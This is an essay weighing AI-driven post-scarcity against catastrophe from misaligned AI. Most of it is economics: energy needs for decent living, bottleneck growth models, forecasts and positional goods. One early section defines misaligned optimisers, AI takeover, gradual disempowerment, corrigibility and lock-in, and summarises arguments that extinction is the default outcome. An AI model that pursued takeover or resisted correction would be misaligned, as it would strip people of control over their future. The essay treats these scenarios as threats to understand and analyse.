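# Post-scarcity societies or catastrophe from misaligned optimisation: which long-run endpoints are plausible

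## What are the two endpoints, and what lies between them?

Two endings dominate writing about where advanced automation leads. In one, machines do the work, everybody has enough, and nobody needs a job to live. In the other, machines far more capable than people pursue the wrong goals, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In June 2025 both appeared on a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank.

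The chart shows US income per head (GDP, the value of a year's production, divided by population) from 1870 to 2024, then splits into four lines to 2050. The first, as Wynne and Derr explain in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, continues the historical trend of about 1.9 per cent a year, which held through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. The second adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, a small boost from AI. The last two assume a "technological singularity", a hypothetical moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and sets off rapid, unpredictable change. In the benign version, machines can produce everything and income climbs almost straight up. In the other, machines become malevolent, humanity goes extinct and income falls to zero. Central banks rarely chart that last possibility, as the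 columnist John Thornhill noted in *Who's right about AI*.

Wynne and Derr saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme, and thought the small AI boost more reasonable. That boost, 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, is the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Compounded over ten years, it leaves income about 3 per cent above trend, which Moneywise, in *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, put at roughly $2,900 per person per year by 2050. The median would leave income about 16 per cent above trend, and the top of the range about a third. Trend growth alone adds more than 60 per cent by 2050, so no figure in the Goldman Sachs range produces anything like the near-vertical line. Both that line and the one that falls to zero require AI to do something other than make workers somewhat more productive.

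The political scientist Sean Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that neither extreme line rests on a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. He is right, and Wynne and Derr themselves label both lines hypothetical. But steady past growth is weaker evidence against the extremes than it looks, because people did the work throughout that period. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out a later acceleration. It treats both growth of around 30 per cent a year and stagnation as plausible.

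A more important limitation for the long run is that the chart shows income per head, which is an average. A country could follow the near-vertical line while a thousand people owned nearly everything, or while machines made every important decision. The chart also represents extinction badly, because income per head is undefined when nobody is alive, even though machines might still be producing a great deal.

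### Three meanings of post-scarcity

"Post-scarcity" covers at least three conditions. The weakest is that everyone has enough food, shelter, medicine and power to meet their basic needs. A more demanding one is that nobody has to work. The most demanding is that nothing anyone desires is scarce. A rich country with a generous welfare state could achieve the weakest while most adults still worked. Wynne and Derr's benign line assumes the most demanding, a world in which machines have "solved" scarcity.

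Taken strictly, that last condition cannot be met. *Four Futures*, Peter Frase's (2011) essay on what might follow capitalism, takes an example from Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, whose characters lack nothing material and compete for "whuffie", a running score of how well other people think of them. This kind of reputation is a positional good, which means its value depends on others having less of it, so no amount of production can give everybody a high rank. The claim worth testing therefore combines the two weaker conditions, and "post-scarcity" without a qualifier means that everyone has what they materially need and nobody has to work to get it.

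The idea of post-scarcity is older than the term. In *Capital*, Karl Marx placed the "realm of freedom" beyond the labour that necessity imposes and named a shorter working day as its basic prerequisite, though he thought some necessary labour would remain under every form of society. He went further in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), describing a higher phase of communism in which wealth flows abundantly, work has become "life's prime want", and each person receives according to need. Critics have often called this passage hopelessly utopian. Frase answers that widespread automation could deliver such a liberation, or come close to it, if somebody also solves the problem of supplying energy and raw materials. John Maynard Keynes, who was not a Marxist, forecast a similar release from economic cares.

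By the 1960s some radicals believed that the technology for abundance already existed. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1971) wrote that machines could already make machines and that humanity stood "on the threshold of a post-scarcity society". He insisted on the word "threshold" because he thought such a society required freedom and security for its people as well as plentiful goods. Bookchin's 1968 essay of the same title argues that scarcity had once been unavoidable but now persisted because the state enforced it. He also warned that the same abundance gives governments new means of surveillance, propaganda and repression. More than half a century later, most adults still work for a living, so either Bookchin was wrong about the machines or he was right about the politics. People who now expect AI to bring abundance also have to ask whether the technology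 can produce it and whether governments will let people share it.

Fiction supplied the details of what a post-scarcity society might look like. *Star Trek* has the replicator, which makes any object on request, and a vaguely described source of nearly free energy. The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation of humans and machines. In Banks's own account, which appears in Crooked Timber's *Iain Banks has died* (2013), production is automated and "nothing and nobody in the Culture is exploited". But its most powerful minds are artificial, and Ivana Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, finds its political structure somewhat unclear.

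### The vocabulary of catastrophe

In Wynne and Derr's bad ending, machines become malevolent. The usual argument for catastrophe doesn't require malice.

An optimiser is any system, such as a machine, a firm or a market, that reliably steers the world towards states that score high on some measure. A chess program steering the board towards checkmate is a simple example. Often the measure is a proxy, which the optimiser pursues in place of what people care about. Hospital managers who pursue short waiting lists, for example, can shorten them by turning patients away. An optimiser is misaligned when its goals conflict with what the people affected want or would endorse, as when a video service maximises hours watched and its users wish they had gone to bed. The harm doesn't require malice, and it grows with the optimiser's capability. The most important case is transformative AI, which can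 do essentially all economically valuable work, so that production no longer needs human labour.

In a takeover, decisive power passes from humans to AI systems and humans cannot get it back. It would be a takeover, for example, if the AI systems running a country's army and communications stopped taking orders and nobody could switch them off. Humans can also lose control without a sudden break, through gradual disempowerment. Ministries, banks and newspapers, for example, might each hand one job after another to AI until human decisions hardly affect anything. One safeguard against both is to build AI that is corrigible, or willing to be corrected, changed or switched off by the people responsible for it. A corrigible system lets its operators stop it halfway through a task, even though the task then fails.

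An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Under the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), a pandemic that killed 95 per cent of humanity would count only if the survivors could not rebuild. Besides extinction, the definition covers any event that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Lock-in could do this without killing anyone. It is the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them, as if a world government of 1700 had used incorruptible machine police to defend slavery for ever.

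In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, the economist Jakub Growiec makes the pessimistic case bluntly. He argues that firms have overwhelming incentives to build ever more capable AI, that its goals are very unlikely to suit long-run human flourishing by chance, and that extinction is therefore the default unless somebody solves the alignment problem first. Most of the disagreement is about the second claim. Developers shape an AI's goals through training, so the goals aren't random, but it takes experiments to find out how well training instils the intended ones.

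### What makes an endpoint plausible

An endpoint is a long-run state of civilisation that tends to persist once reached. A plausible endpoint must be physically possible, reachable from the present, and stable.

Physics excludes rather little. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture proposes that if scientific and technological effort doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He allows that the conjecture could be false, for instance if a technology is possible but too hard ever to develop. Even if it is true, it does not cover how people use those capabilities, so physical possibility is not enough for post-scarcity. A civilisation may acquire the means to feed everyone and still leave some people hungry.

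The path to either endpoint starts from the state of AI in December 2026. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved mathematical problems open for decades. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

The economic statistics lag well behind. Moneywise reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the US economy, and that fewer than a fifth of US business establishments were using AI. The gap may mean that the technology matters less than it seems to, or it may be the ordinary delay before firms reorganise around a new tool. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* offers a way to find out by following productivity growth, the share of income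 that goes to owners of capital, and the part of that share that goes to information capital. All three should rise if AI is taking over production.

The two endpoints differ greatly in stability. Extinction is permanent once it happens, because nobody is left to reverse it. A post-scarcity society lasts only if it survives every change of government and every new technology, and if one parliament guarantees free food and housing, the next can repeal the guarantee.

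### The futures in between

The least dramatic alternative is slow ordinary growth. AI might turn out to be what Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank called "a damp squib", according to Moneywise. It might also be useful but held back by a bottleneck, a task that cannot be automated and that limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. Slow growth is a respectable forecast for 2050 but fails as an endpoint, because growth of 1.9 per cent a year would make people about 280 times richer in three centuries and roughly 150 million times richer in a thousand years. Growth would stop or society would turn into something else long before then. Baum and colleagues, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, likewise judge that the status quo is unlikely to persist into the distant future.

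Bostrom doubts that growth could level off and stay level. If people chose to ban further technological development, the ban would have to hold in every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. Any system of surveillance or mind control strong enough to enforce it would probably transform human life by itself.

Abundance might also reach only a few people. Frase sorts futures after automation by whether resources are plentiful and whether society is equal, and he calls the plentiful but unequal one "rentism". In it, replicators can make goods, but a company owns the designs and charges a licence fee even for a cup of tea. By then the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, has fallen close to zero, so customers have almost no wages to pay with. Frase thinks this would push the owners towards redistribution, although each would prefer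 that the others paid for it. His argument assumes that the owners still need customers. Owners whose machines could build, farm and guard for them might not need customers, and then the pressure to share would have to come from politics.

Frase's two questions don't cover whether people are still in control. In a world of abundance under AI rule, everyone has plenty and nobody has to work, but the machines decide, which is how a suspicious citizen might describe the Culture. Such a world could meet the definitions of both post-scarcity and takeover. Whether it would count as a success depends as much on values as on forecasting, and a rich world can also fail in other ways.

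The remaining possibility is recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end. Every historical collapse has been local, and other societies survived, but a nuclear war or a failure of tightly linked global systems could destroy every society at once. Bostrom accepts that this might happen, perhaps more than once, but finds it hard to believe that it could go on for ever. The cause would have to be strong enough to destroy every advanced civilisation, including those that knew about earlier collapses and had prepared, yet never strong enough to cause human extinction. That balance will probably fail eventually, and humanity will then either die out or build a civilisation that lasts.

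## Could production meet everyone's material needs?

Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, in *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), estimated how much energy it would take to give everyone alive in 2050, about 10 billion people, a decent material life. They listed goods and services, set an amount of each per person, and multiplied each amount by the energy needed to supply one unit with the most efficient available technology. They then added up the results for each country. The totals include the energy used to make things as well as to run them, such as the energy for a flat's building materials and its heating.

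The standard is modest but recognisably modern. Each person has 15 square metres of living space, kept at around 20°C all year. They get 50 litres of clean water and a little over 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and four kilograms of new clothes and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. A household of four has a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. Hospitals are open to all, and children go to school from five to nineteen.

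All this comes to 149 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That is a steady 485 watts per person, about half of what a small electric heater draws. The total is less than 40 per cent of world energy use at the time of the study, even though it would supply a population about 30 per cent larger.

The figure is so low because Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assumed that the world replaces all its buildings with very efficient ones, most people travel by public transport, and nobody eats much meat. They also tried a looser version with smaller households, more meat, more flying, more private cars and less advanced technology. The requirement rose to just under 400 exajoules, which is close to what the world uses now. Current energy use could therefore support either a frugal but decent life for everyone with a lot to spare, or a more comfortable one with almost nothing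 left over.

Hickel and Sullivan (2024) estimate in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* that meeting everyone's needs would also take 3.3 to 4.7 tonnes of materials per person per year. The lower figure assumes vegetarian diets, more timber in construction and a shift of about half of today's car travel to public transport. For 8.5 billion people, the total is 28 to 40 billion tonnes a year, or 29 to 42 per cent of what the world used in 2019. That is a low estimate of the population in 2050, but at the same rates even 10 billion people would need no more than half of current use.

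### Why people still go without

The world uses more than enough energy and materials to give everyone a decent material life, yet Hickel and Sullivan estimate that at least 6.4 billion people, more than 80 per cent of humanity, lack something on the decent-living list. The number is rough because they extrapolate from a study covering two-thirds of the population of low- and middle-income countries, but it would have to be too high by billions for most people to have everything on the list.

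Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, examined where energy and materials are used. With the technology in common use today, a decent life takes about 22 gigajoules of energy per person per year. Average world use is 55, enough to meet the need two and a half times over if shared equally. Since no country shares equally, they also calculated how much each country would have to use on average for its poorest tenth to reach the minimum at its present level of inequality. That raises the world requirement to 43 gigajoules per person, still below actual use.

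Yet half of all countries fall short. India uses 17 gigajoules per person but would need an average of about 38, and it would need 20.5 even if its people shared everything equally. Of the 59 countries short of energy, only 14 could close the gap by becoming as equal as Norway or Slovenia, and the other 45 have to use more energy. Energy and material use has grown four times faster in the countries that already have enough, and on these trends at least one country in five will still be short in 2100. The energy data stop in 2015, so they exclude the past decade of growth in India and elsewhere.

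Poverty today is therefore a distribution problem for the world as a whole, but a production problem for many of the countries where poor people live. Redistribution between countries is also harder than the totals suggest. Hickel and Sullivan treat energy and material use as a proxy for productive capacity, but a power station in Canada cannot light homes in Malawi, and saving jet fuel does not by itself build a clinic. They do cite an encouraging estimate that building the infrastructure to close the gaps by 2040 would take about 19 exajoules a year, less than 5 per cent of world energy use.

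Growth in a poor country doesn't guarantee that everyone's material needs are met either. Hickel and Sullivan point to China, where on their preferred measure an average of 5.6 per cent of people could not afford basic food and shelter in the 1980s. The rate peaked at 68 per cent during the market reforms of the 1990s, because the prices of necessities rose faster than poor people's incomes. On the World Bank's measure, however, extreme poverty fell from 88 per cent in 1981 to zero by 2018. Hickel and Sullivan's 1980s figure may be too low, since low official prices overstate what people could buy if shops ran out. But price rises can still leave poor people less able to afford necessities as an economy grows, and this would also happen in an automated economy if machines made most things cheap but left housing expensive.

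All of these estimates leave out labour, so they count the energy that heats a hospital but not the people who staff it. They can show that the world has the physical means to meet everyone's needs, but post-scarcity also requires that nobody has to work, which depends on automation.

### Growth when machines do everything

In an ordinary economy, each added machine contributes less if the number of workers stays the same. If a bakery buys more ovens but hires no more bakers, the second oven adds less output than the first, and the tenth adds almost nothing. This is why an economy cannot keep growing through investment alone and also needs population growth and new ideas.

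If machines did every task, including building and repairing machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Twice as many machines would make twice as much output, and part of that output would be more machines. Suppose the machines are worth 100, produce output worth 40 a year, and wear out at 5 per cent a year, and their owners reinvest a fifth of the output. The owners add 8 and lose 5, so the economy grows by 3 per cent every year. If they reinvested half, it would grow by 15 per cent. If a better design doubled what each machine produces, growth would rise from 3 to 11 per cent at the original rate of reinvestment. If designs kept improving, growth would keep speeding up.

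In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might prevent this. Jones and Tonetti (2026) recount these findings in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The bottlenecks apply even if AI researchers are brilliant, though how far AI can speed up its own development is a separate question.

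### What a bottleneck does

Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links". How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can make up for less of one task by doing more of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would make total output unlimited. Between zero and 1, every task is a potential bottleneck.

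The arithmetic is simplest at 0.5. Sort all tasks into two groups with outputs X and Z. Total output Y then follows

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, the second group's part of the right-hand side, as a fraction of the whole, equals the share of spending that goes to it. Call that share s. Now let AI make the second group's tasks free and unlimited, and leave the inputs to the first group as they were. The term b/Z vanishes, 1/Y shrinks to 1 − s of its old size, and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

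If AI makes half of the economy free, output doubles, and if it makes nine-tenths free, output rises tenfold. Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If one step takes an hour of a ten-hour job, speeding up all the other steps lets you do the job at most ten times as fast.

On this account, even unlimited output from a small sector adds little to GDP. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, so infinite free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider making half of all labour free, which they take to be roughly the cognitive half. That labour accounts for a third of GDP, and making it free would raise output by 50 per cent, a large gain by any historical standard but far short of near-vertical growth.

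Two of the assumptions are questionable. One is the elasticity, σ. For any value below 1, the general formula raises 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ). Making nine-tenths of the economy free multiplies output by only 2.7 at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, but by a thousand at 0.75. Published estimates range from below 1 to above it, and above 1 the bottleneck disappears. The formula is therefore useful for understanding the logic but unreliable for estimating the size of the gain.

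The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. Suppose instead that people initially did all the work, and that everyone whose task became free moved into the remaining tasks and did them equally well. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then rise fourfold when half the economy became free, and a hundredfold when nine-tenths did. Retraining on that scale would be slow and imperfect, so the actual increase should lie somewhere between the results of the two calculations. In both, output stays finite until every task is free.

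Jones and Tonetti show that if 5 per cent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year. Their examples include professional sport and delicate business negotiations, which people don't need for food or shelter. GDP could therefore grow slowly even if food and electricity were nearly free. But Jones and Tonetti also list running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a dementia patient through a confused night, and a decent life includes education, housing and healthcare. As long as people have to do this work, a society can be post-scarcity only if enough of them choose to do it when they could live without a job.

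Jones and Tonetti give a plausible account of how weak links held back growth in the past, but I would not rely on their estimate of how much growth depended on automating new tasks. They calculate that 87 per cent of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved as they did but had never spread to new tasks. In their account, that growth came from moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. However, they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in which years, and they call this their "heroic measurement". If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

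*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also concludes that weak links delay the large gains, because nearly all of them must be removed before growth takes off, but may make the dangers arrive sooner. Someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for instance by using a superhuman programming system to hack the financial system.

### The forecasts and their assumptions

The economist Daron Acemoglu has made the lowest prominent forecast, expecting AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 per cent over ten years. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), he divides work into easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple route to it, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. He expects AI to make little headway on the hard tasks, so it would affect only about 5 per cent of output.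 AI's recent proofs of long-open mathematical problems don't fit this division well, because a proof has a clear measure of success but the route to it isn't simple.

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues vary how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it helps, and how often it replaces a worker outright. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that the data cannot yet rule out any of them. In their model, AI can do only cognitive work. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

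*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers, and firms can copy it as often as their computers allow. Sytsma ran both scenarios a thousand times, varying the assumptions about the technology.

| Forecast | What AI does | Result |
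|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Affects about 5% of output | Productivity 0.71% higher after ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Performs 4% of tasks by 2030; half of that use replaces workers | GDP 1.6% above its path without AI; growth of 2.4% a year by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Performs 12% of tasks; three-quarters replaces workers | GDP 8.3% above; growth of 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Performs 30% of tasks; nine-tenths replaces workers | GDP 32.4% above; growth of 15.4% |
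| Sytsma, Tool World | Assists people only | Average growth of 2.0% a year to 2045 |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Replaces workers and researchers; alignment is solved | Average growth of 5.8% a year to 2045 |

The gap between Sytsma's two worlds comes partly from his assumptions. The number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World, so he calls the faster growth "unsurprising". His range for how many AI workers a unit of computing power can support spans a factor of a thousand, and he calls some of his other assumptions "pure speculation". A few explosive runs also pull up the 5.8 per cent average; the median is 4.6 per cent. Agent World assumes that somebody has made the AI safe, so it describes the benefits of solving alignment but does not estimate the chance of solving it.

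Some people expect much faster growth. Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, in which the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, reaches growth of 13 per cent by 2040. In a reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 per cent by then. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, which continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above trend. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to whether weak links seriously constrain growth. More data on what AI can do in a laboratory won't settle that question, because a weak link is by definition something AI isn't doing.

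In the extreme scenario, AI takes over much of the office work, but builders, cooks and care assistants are needed as much as before. Their wages end up 34 per cent higher than they would without AI, which raises the cost of a house or a night of care. A country could become a third richer in four years while some necessities become harder to supply cheaply. Robots that can build and nurse would do more to meet everyone's material needs than another improvement in software.

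The forecasts are also for the United States, which already uses several times the energy its people need for a decent life, rather than for poorer countries, where production most needs to grow. Faster American growth might help India or Malawi by making technology cheaper, but these figures are not evidence that it would.

Evidence from 2026 fits the idea of weak links and a simple delay in AI's effects equally well. Use of AI has grown rapidly, yet Korinek and colleagues see only muted effects on the US labour market so far. AI Frontiers reported in May that patents per researcher, a rough measure of research productivity, showed no obvious upturn either.

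AI still does very little of the economy's work. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that it affects about 14 per cent of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 per cent of the total. If weak links (tasks that machines cannot yet do) are holding back growth, better AI will keep producing disappointing results until machines can do those tasks too. If firms are merely slow to reorganise, growth should pick up within a few years without any new breakthrough.

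### Physical ceilings

Even an economy with no bottleneck tasks would face a physical limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), while Earth absorbs roughly 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 6,100 times as much. If energy use grew at 2.3 per cent a year, which is close to a tenfold increase every century, it would match the absorbed sunlight in about 380 years. At 15 per cent, roughly the growth rate at the end of the extreme scenario, it would take about 60 years. The number of years is ln(6,100) divided by ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate. Even a limit ten times higher would therefore add only about a century at the slower rate and 16 years at the faster one.

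Life would become impossible well before waste heat equalled the sunlight Earth absorbs. At that point, Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the average surface temperature would climb from about 15°C to nearly 70°C, before any feedbacks. Waste heat equal to around one per cent of absorbed sunlight would already warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far. Energy use would reach that level in about 180 years if it grew by 2.3 per cent a year, and in about 30 years if it grew by 15 per cent.

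This calculation assumes that energy use grows as fast as the economy. More efficient use of energy could let output keep rising for a while on a fixed supply. Solar power adds little heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but it cannot supply more energy than the sunlight that arrives. Moving industry into space would avoid the limit on Earth.

Material needs are far below this ceiling. The 149 exajoules a year for decent living equal 4.7 terawatts, and the one per cent mark is about 260 times higher. It is still nearly a hundred times higher than the looser version of decent living would require. Even if 10 billion people each used 200 gigajoules a year, about the American level, they would need only around 63 terawatts, a nineteenth of the mark. The margin is so wide because needs level off. A person can eat only so much and heat only so many rooms, whereas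 total use growing at a constant rate increases without limit.

Climate change and the supply of materials set much nearer limits. When Millward-Hopkins and colleagues wrote in 2020, non-fossil sources supplied nearly 70 exajoules, almost half the energy needed for everyone to live decently. They cite an International Energy Agency projection of about 130 exajoules by 2050 under policies governments had already announced. Clean energy could therefore come close to meeting this frugal standard without any help from AI. By contrast, Hickel and Sullivan calculate that rich-country consumption for everyone would take about three times the world's current energy use and two and a half times its material use, even for 8.5 billion people. An economy growing at 15 per cent a year doubles every five years. Unless efficiency doubled as quickly, the strain on the climate, land and mines would come overwhelmingly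 from what people want beyond a decent life.

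## What would stay scarce in a very rich world?

Material needs level off, but people may never run out of other things to want. The strongest argument that scarcity will never end starts from this point, and John Maynard Keynes accepted part of it even though he predicted that humanity would solve its economic problem. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he forecast that, without important wars or important population growth, living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. People would then work about fifteen hours a week, mainly because idleness would make them unhappy.

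Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as hunger, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them makes them feel superior. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, and then to prefer to put their energy into things other than getting richer.

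### How the forecast turned out

Keynes was right about income growth. Crafts (2021) calculates in *The 15-Hour Week* that British GDP per person was a little over five times as high in 2011 as in 1931, despite a world war and slower growth than in most other advanced economies. Bibow (2024) judges in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* that the rich countries are on track to reach or exceed his forecast by 2030.

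Keynes was wrong to expect a fifteen-hour week, which comes to 780 hours a year. British men in work averaged 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. Over those 80 years, hours fell by about 12 per cent for each doubling of income. If that pattern continued, Britain would have to become roughly a hundred times richer than it was in 2011 before men worked as little as Keynes expected.

Over a lifetime the gap is much smaller. In 1931 a 20-year-old man could expect less than five years of retirement, and in 2011 more than sixteen. Over the same period, paid work fell from 38.5 to 22.8 per cent of the waking hours he had left. Crafts reconstructs what Keynes might have predicted for a whole lifetime, which is a 53 per cent rise in time outside paid work. The actual rise was 58 per cent. But men now spend more of this time on housework, so leisure alone grew by 42 per cent, well short of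 the 56.5 per cent in the reconstruction. These figures cover only men. The share of married women in employment rose from 10 per cent in 1931 to 49 per cent in 1971, so the paid hours of a typical couple fell by much less than the husband's, if they fell at all.

A pay rise lets people afford more time off but also makes that time more expensive, so hours fell less than incomes rose. A free afternoon costs £40 in lost pay at £10 an hour and £200 at £50 an hour. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours have fallen by a little under 0.5 per cent a year across countries and over the long run, which suggests that the first effect is only slightly stronger. Keynes's forecast needed a fall of about 1.2 per cent a year. In a VoxEU column, Boppart and Krusell report that France and Germany came close, at about 1 per cent a year since the war,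 while American hours showed no overall trend. They attribute the American exception partly to tax cuts and to stagnant wages for most workers, so politics as well as technology seems to affect how much people work.

Crafts adds that longer retirements cost money. A man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and another 18.3 in 2011, so a man retiring at that age in 2011 needed about 1.6 times the savings to live equally well. New inventions also kept adding to people's absolute needs, which are the needs they have whatever their neighbours own. For example, nobody could buy antibiotics in 1930.

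The failure of the fifteen-hour week to arrive is weak evidence about a world with transformative AI. People kept working partly because an hour's work paid more and more. If machines could do the same work for almost nothing, an hour of human work might earn very little. Post-scarcity also requires only that nobody has to work, and plenty of people might still choose to. A British couple living comfortably on their pensions already don't have to work, although they rely on other people who do.

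### Rank and exclusivity

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1970s book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch developed Keynes's idea of relative needs into a theory of positional goods, including social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. His son Donald Hirsch recounts in *Note Biografiche* that the definition covered anything scarce by nature or by social convention, and anything that gets worse as more people use it, such as a road.

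Competition for these goods can force people to spend more just to keep their position, much as nobody in a crowd sees better when everyone stands on tiptoe. Donald Hirsch applies this comparison to women's work. Once most couples have two incomes, a woman may have to take a job just to meet her household's basic material aspirations.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, replies that people can nearly always opt out. Someone who can't afford Manhattan can live well in Omaha, and nobody's happiness depends on owning a Rembrandt. This argument is good for paintings but weak for a family that must live in an expensive city because the jobs are there. Opting out would be easier in a world without compulsory work.

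People seem to want exclusive things even when they can't show them off. In experiments that the economist Alex Imas describes in *What will be scarce?*, people offered roughly twice as much for an identical product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. In a related experiment, making an art print one of a kind raised its value by 44 per cent if a person had made it but by only 21 per cent if AI had, apparently because people assumed that a machine could always make another.

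Technology therefore doesn't remove the scarcity of top ranks, though it can allow more contests. Only one person can be the richest in the world, but a society with more free time can have more chess clubs and choirs, each with its own best player or singer. Someone who ranks low in one contest may do well in another.

### Ten plots by the sea

A hypothetical coastal town has 100 households and ten plots on the shore. The poorest household earns £11,000 a year, the next £12,000, and so on up to £110,000. Each will pay up to a fifth of its income to rent a plot. The ten richest households get the plots for just over £20,000 a year each, because the eleventh-richest will offer up to £20,000.

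If every income rises tenfold and the price of factory goods stays the same, the rent rises to just over £200,000, and the same ten households live by the sea. The other 90 can buy ten times as much furniture as before, but they still can't afford to live there.

Engineers could build an artificial shore with ten more plots, and ten more households would move in, but the rent would fall only to about £180,000. A good substitute would lower the rent more. If simulated beaches became so convincing that people would pay only a fiftieth of their income for a real one, the rent would drop back to about £20,000.

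In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that products in fixed supply rarely come to dominate the economy, because high prices give people a reason to invent alternatives. He points out that farmers have repeatedly found ways to grow food on less land. Natural beaches will still be scarce, but their scarcity may matter less if people have good substitutes.

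Everyone needs a home, unlike a sea view. If the town had 100 households and only 90 homes, a tenfold rise in every income would still leave ten households without anywhere to live unless more homes were built. There is plenty of land. At the 15 square metres per person in the decent-living estimates, single-storey homes for 10 billion people would cover about 150,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Bangladesh and a thousandth of the world's land. Housing is scarce mainly in particular places, often because the rules there limit building. Residents may still vote to keep new houses out even when machines can build them cheaply.

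### Help from other people

Some services are hard to automate because customers want a person to provide them. Economists expect these services to become relatively expensive, an effect they call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Suppose a carpenter makes one chair an hour, a teacher gives one lesson an hour, and both earn the same. A lesson then costs as much as a chair. If new machines let the carpenter make ten chairs an hour, carpenters' pay, measured in chairs, rises tenfold. Schools have to match it or lose their teachers, so a lesson now costs as much as ten chairs.

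The carpenter can still buy a lesson with an hour's pay. But someone on a fixed allowance worth ten chairs could once buy ten lessons and can now buy only one. Cost disease therefore threatens people on fixed payments more than wage earners, and a world without work could have a great many people on fixed payments.

Imas sees an advantage in cost disease, because it keeps people employed. He expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is buying. It includes nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality, and he counts nearly 50 million Americans already working in such fields. His main example is Starbucks, which tried to automate more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and went back to hiring more baristas, though one company's reversal is weak evidence. Imas also cites research that attributes over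 three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

Trammell doubts that demand for human service will keep up as people get richer. In a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending, because inventors kept producing other things to buy. Trammell is more convincing than Imas about performers, but nurses and teachers are a harder case for him, because he lists their work among the services whose need for labour has been difficult to reduce.

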